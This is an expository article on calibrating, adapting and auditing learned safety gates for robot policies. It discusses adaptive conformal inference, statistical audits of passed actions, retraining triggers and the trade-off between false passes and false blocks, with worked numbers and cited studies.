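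Seo and colleagues caution that a prediction can be wrong even when the input is familiar. Their calibration limits false alarms on familiar data, but not missed dangers. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) makes the same distinction for its own failure detector and explains that guaranteeing detection would require either failure data or assumptions about what the unfamiliar situations will be like.

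In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal trained a world model on a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. UNISafe's uncertainty stayed below its threshold until the car crashed, because all the networks had learned the same wrong speed and so their predictions agreed.

A learning policy could make it more common for the networks to agree on a wrong prediction. If the policy earns reward in a region where they do, training will reinforce its visits there, as with a critic's other false passes. Seo and colleagues didn't test this, because they didn't train a policy with their gate in place.

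### Adjusting the threshold after errors

UNISafe keeps its threshold fixed once the robot is running. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, instead adjusts a safety margin after each prediction. The program keeps a record of past errors and chooses a margin large enough to cover a share 1 − αₜ of them. It then checks whether that margin covered the newest error and updates

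αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ · (α − errₜ)

Here α is the miss rate the engineer will accept, λ is the step size, and errₜ is 1 if the error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers αₜ, which widens the next margin.

Suppose α is 0.2, λ is 0.05, and the critic's past errors are spread evenly between 0 and 10 percentage points of risk. Each miss then lowers αₜ by 0.04, and each covered error raises it by 0.01. Ignoring the small effect of new errors on the record, four steps might look like this:

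| Step | αₜ | Margin | New error | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 8.0 points | 9.0 points | No |
| 2 | 0.16 | 8.4 points | 9.5 points | No |
| 3 | 0.12 | 8.8 points | 6.0 points | Yes |
| 4 | 0.13 | 8.7 points | 3.0 points | Yes |

If the gate adds the margin to each risk estimate and has a 10% limit on the total, it passes an action with an estimate of 1.5% at step 1 but blocks it at step 3. After five misses in a row from the start, αₜ would reach zero and the margin would become infinite, so the fallback policy would take over.

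The method guarantees that the average miss rate approaches α, even if the data change unpredictably. With these settings, the rate after T steps differs from 20% by at most 17/T, so it could still be as high as 37% after 100 steps but is at most 21.7% after 1,000. The guarantee doesn't restrict when the misses happen, so they could all come when the robot is close to falling. *OpenTwin* (2026), which uses such a gate for mobile networks, explains that a limit of 0.1 means accepting roughly one unsafe action in ten decisions over the long run.

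The rule is hard to apply to a safety critic because a robot never observes the true risk of an action. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, instead compare each risk estimate with the critic's training target, which they compute one step after the action from the critic's rating of the state the robot has reached. If the original estimate was more optimistic than this target, they record the difference as an error and may raise the threshold.

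They tested this on a simulated car that drove towards goals for 1,000 steps while avoiding obstacles. The results are averages over 25 runs:

| Gate | Steps rated unsafe | Steps under fallback control | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 287 | – | 5.9 |
| Fixed threshold | 140 | 435 | 1.2 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.5 | 54 | 438 | 1.0 |
| Adaptive, α = 0.1 | 20 | 463 | 0.8 |

The adaptive gate greatly reduced unsafe steps while using the fallback policy only slightly more often. However, Huriot and colleagues counted a step as unsafe when the learned critic rated it unsafe, so the table doesn't show how many collisions the gate prevented. Their guarantee also concerns the critic's ratings. If the critic misjudges both the action and the state it leads to, the two ratings agree and the threshold doesn't change.

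Cao and Bansal saw this happen in their slippery zone. The error that Huriot and colleagues' method measures stayed at zero for several steps after the car sped up, and the car crashed. Cao and Bansal therefore measure the gap between the state the world model predicts and the state it infers from the next camera image. Adaptive conformal inference turns recent gaps into a radius around the next predicted state, and the gate uses the worst safety rating within that radius.

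Cao and Bansal had a real robot arm replay failed attempts to throw a tomato into a bin, and counted how many each gate saved. When the arm jerked the tomato out of its dustpan, both their gate and UNISafe saved many throws. With delayed camera images, the best of the other gates saved only half as many as theirs. Cao and Bansal note that their method is reactive and doesn't guarantee safety. It also can't detect every critic error. If the world model correctly predicts an unusual posture but the critic wrongly rates that posture as safe, the method has no gap to measure.

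In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) come closer to the case of a learning policy. They trained a network to predict a robot's movements, then kept it fixed for two million steps while a task policy learned. The gate estimated properties such as friction from recent movements and adjusted its margin to cover recent prediction errors. In simulated driving and pushing tasks, this gate combined with a safety term in the policy's objective gave lower violation rates than six other methods, with competitive rewards. The main comparisons don't include the same gate with a fixed margin, so they don't show how much the adjustment contributed.

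Kwon and colleagues warn that trusting the probabilistic guarantee when its assumptions don't hold can create false confidence. A well-chosen fixed margin may be enough. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) found that such margins stayed competitive and concluded that adjusting them online has no universal advantage.

A threshold that adjusts itself without observing errors can make matters worse. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (Atarmla, 2026) studies monitors that raise their threshold after each alarm to keep the alarm rate at a chosen level. Suppose a monitor has a target alarm rate of 5% and adjusts its threshold with a step size of 0.1. If the scores rise by 0.0001 per step, the alarm rate rises only to 5.1%. After 10,000 steps, the scores have risen by 1, and the threshold has risen with them. A gate that kept its block rate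 constant in this way would gradually allow riskier actions as the policy learned to propose them.

### Auditing what the gate lets through

A more direct check is to sample actions the gate just passed and test whether they were dangerous. In a simulator, an engineer can replay each action and then let the fallback policy take over, as in the simulation gate of Oh and colleagues. If the fallback policy can't prevent a failure, the action was a false pass.

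Suppose 3,000 independently sampled passes include no false pass. If a share p of all passes were dangerous, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting that to 5% gives p ≈ 0.1%, which is the 95% upper bound on the share of passed actions that are dangerous. The bound rises if the audit finds false passes:

| False passes among 3,000 | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.16% |
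| 2 | 0.21% |
| 3 | 0.26% |

The samples have to be independent. A robot that acts 50 times a second makes 3,000 decisions in one minute, but a minute of steady walking repeats much the same movement. One decision chosen at random from each of 3,000 attempts would be much better evidence.

Even a 0.1% risk of failure per action may be too high. In the earlier walking robot example, a 0.1% chance of a fall at each step meant a fall in 39% of attempts. Engineers can audit whole attempts instead of single actions. If 300 attempts produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1% per attempt.

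A clean audit also doesn't prove that the critic is good at detecting danger. If only one in 10,000 proposals is dangerous, a gate that blocks nothing has a 74% chance of producing no false passes in 3,000 samples. The audit shows that the executed policy is safe now, but the gate might fail once the policy proposes dangerous actions more often. Measuring what share of dangerous proposals the critic misses also requires testing the proposals it blocks.

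### Why the original test set isn't enough

Suppose a long stride has a 20% chance of causing a fall, but the critic rates it as safe. The old policy takes a long stride once in every 10,000 actions, so 3,000 actions that the critic passes include an average of 0.3 long strides and 0.06 falls. The chance of seeing no falls in the original test is 94%, and that result gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the fall rate, which is correct for the old policy. If the new policy takes a long stride on every third action, 3,000 passed actions lead to about 200 falls. Rerunning the original test would give the same result, and reweighting its records wouldn't help if they contain no long strides.

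Conformal methods have the same limitation. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) points out that the usual guarantee requires a policy fixed in advance, but a gate's safety margin changes the behaviour used to calculate that margin. In its example, the errors measured during calibration don't overlap at all with those in use. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) also warns that its guarantee may fail when the robot's own actions change the situations it meets.

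*DEPLOY-RL* (2026) tests policies one by one and limits how often it wrongly approves an unsafe one. Its proof assumes that the new policy and those used for calibration are interchangeable draws from one distribution. Successive versions from a training run fit this assumption poorly, because the newest has had more training than the others.

### When to retrain

An audit's result applies only to the policy tested, so engineers have to repeat the audit as the policy learns. In the earlier example of a policy learning to exploit a gate, the ratio of false passes to safe actions grew by 10% per round of training. An audit of 3,000 passes would find about three false passes at the start, nine after ten rounds and 22 after 20. Auditing every ten rounds would reveal the growth long before round 72, when dangerous actions would outnumber safe ones.

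Repeated audits need larger samples, because each one has a chance of missing a problem. To keep 95% confidence overall across 20 clean audits, an engineer would need about 6,000 passes in each for the same 0.1% bound.

Engineers can set a trigger for retraining based on the share of false passes they will accept. If they accept 0.2%, they should stop and investigate when they find two or more false passes in 3,000, because the upper bound on the rate is then above 0.2%. This rule would miss a gate with a true rate of 0.2% in only 1.7% of audits, though it would also flag a gate with a true rate of 0.02% unnecessarily in about 12% of them.

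Some warning signs should prompt an audit before the next scheduled one:

- Some actions have become more than twice as likely as they were at the last audit. Even if the robot met the same states as before, the share of false passes could then have doubled.
- The share of unfamiliar inputs has risen. If a detector normally flags 5% of inputs, 7% of 1,000 independent inputs is almost three standard deviations too many.
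- Failures follow passed actions too often. If the true rate were 0.1%, three or more failures in 300 independent passes would have a chance of only about 0.4%.

A change in the robot, its surroundings or the definition of failure also calls for a new audit straight away.

Sometimes an engineer can adjust a critic's threshold instead of retraining it. In the language-model experiments, a frozen critic kept ranking answers well while its best threshold drifted. If freshly labelled passes and blocks show this pattern, the engineer can move the threshold and keep the critic. If the critic ranks dangerous actions below safe ones, no threshold will separate them, and it needs new training data. The false passes from the audit are useful training examples, but the next audit then has to use new examples. While the critic is being retrained, the robot can go back to the last policy that passed.

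### What the extra caution costs

Stricter thresholds, wider margins and uncertainty checks make the gate reject more actions that are safe. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian measured this effect in simulated mazes, where a planner pushes a ball towards a goal. Each maze contains a block that is visible only in the camera images. The gate checks every push and brakes the ball if it rejects one.

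They compared three critics. One reads the compressed images of a world model trained without safety labels, and another reads those of a world model trained partly on safety labels. The last has its own image network, trained only on safety labels. For each critic, they set the threshold so that the gate would pass a chosen share of dangerous pushes, then counted how many safe pushes it blocked:

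| Dangerous pushes passed (target) | Safe pushes blocked, ordinary world model | Safe pushes blocked, world model with safety labels | Safe pushes blocked, separate network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 5% | 20% | 20% | 11% |
| 2% | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| 0.2% | 67% | 64% | 28% |

Reducing false passes from 2% to 0.2% roughly doubled false blocks for the first two critics and increased them by about three quarters for the separate network. With false passes at 2%, the planner reached 39% of reachable goals using the ordinary world model, 32% using the partly safety-trained one and 72% using the separate network. Without a gate, the planner also reached 72%, but 48% of all attempts ended in a collision, compared with 7% when it used the separate network.

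The critics differed so much because a gate can't separate safe from dangerous actions if its input lacks the relevant information. To measure this, Mootz and colleagues sorted recorded pushes into groups with similar inputs. To block every dangerous push, a gate that makes one decision per group must also block the safe pushes in the same groups. With the ordinary world model, 96–97% of safe pushes shared a group with a dangerous one, compared with 44–46% with the separate network.

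The average rate of false passes also hid a weakness in detecting dangers caused by the block. The gate on the ordinary world model passed 1.8% of all dangerous pushes, close to its target, but it passed 15.3% of those that were dangerous because of the block. The researchers also built 600 pairs of scenes in which only the block's position differed, so that the same push was safe in one scene and dangerous in the other. The ordinary model's gate treated both scenes the same way in every pair, blocking the push in 484 pairs and passing it in 116. The separate network's gate got both scenes right in 86% of pairs.

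An audit should therefore report each kind of danger separately. It should also test the critic on actions the current policy proposes. Mootz and colleagues calibrated their gates on random pushes, so their 2% limit doesn't extend to the pushes a planner chooses. If an audit finds that the critic can't detect something, such as the block, a stricter threshold would prevent the resulting collisions only by also rejecting the same pushes when they are safe. The engineer would do better to replace the critic with one that can detect it.
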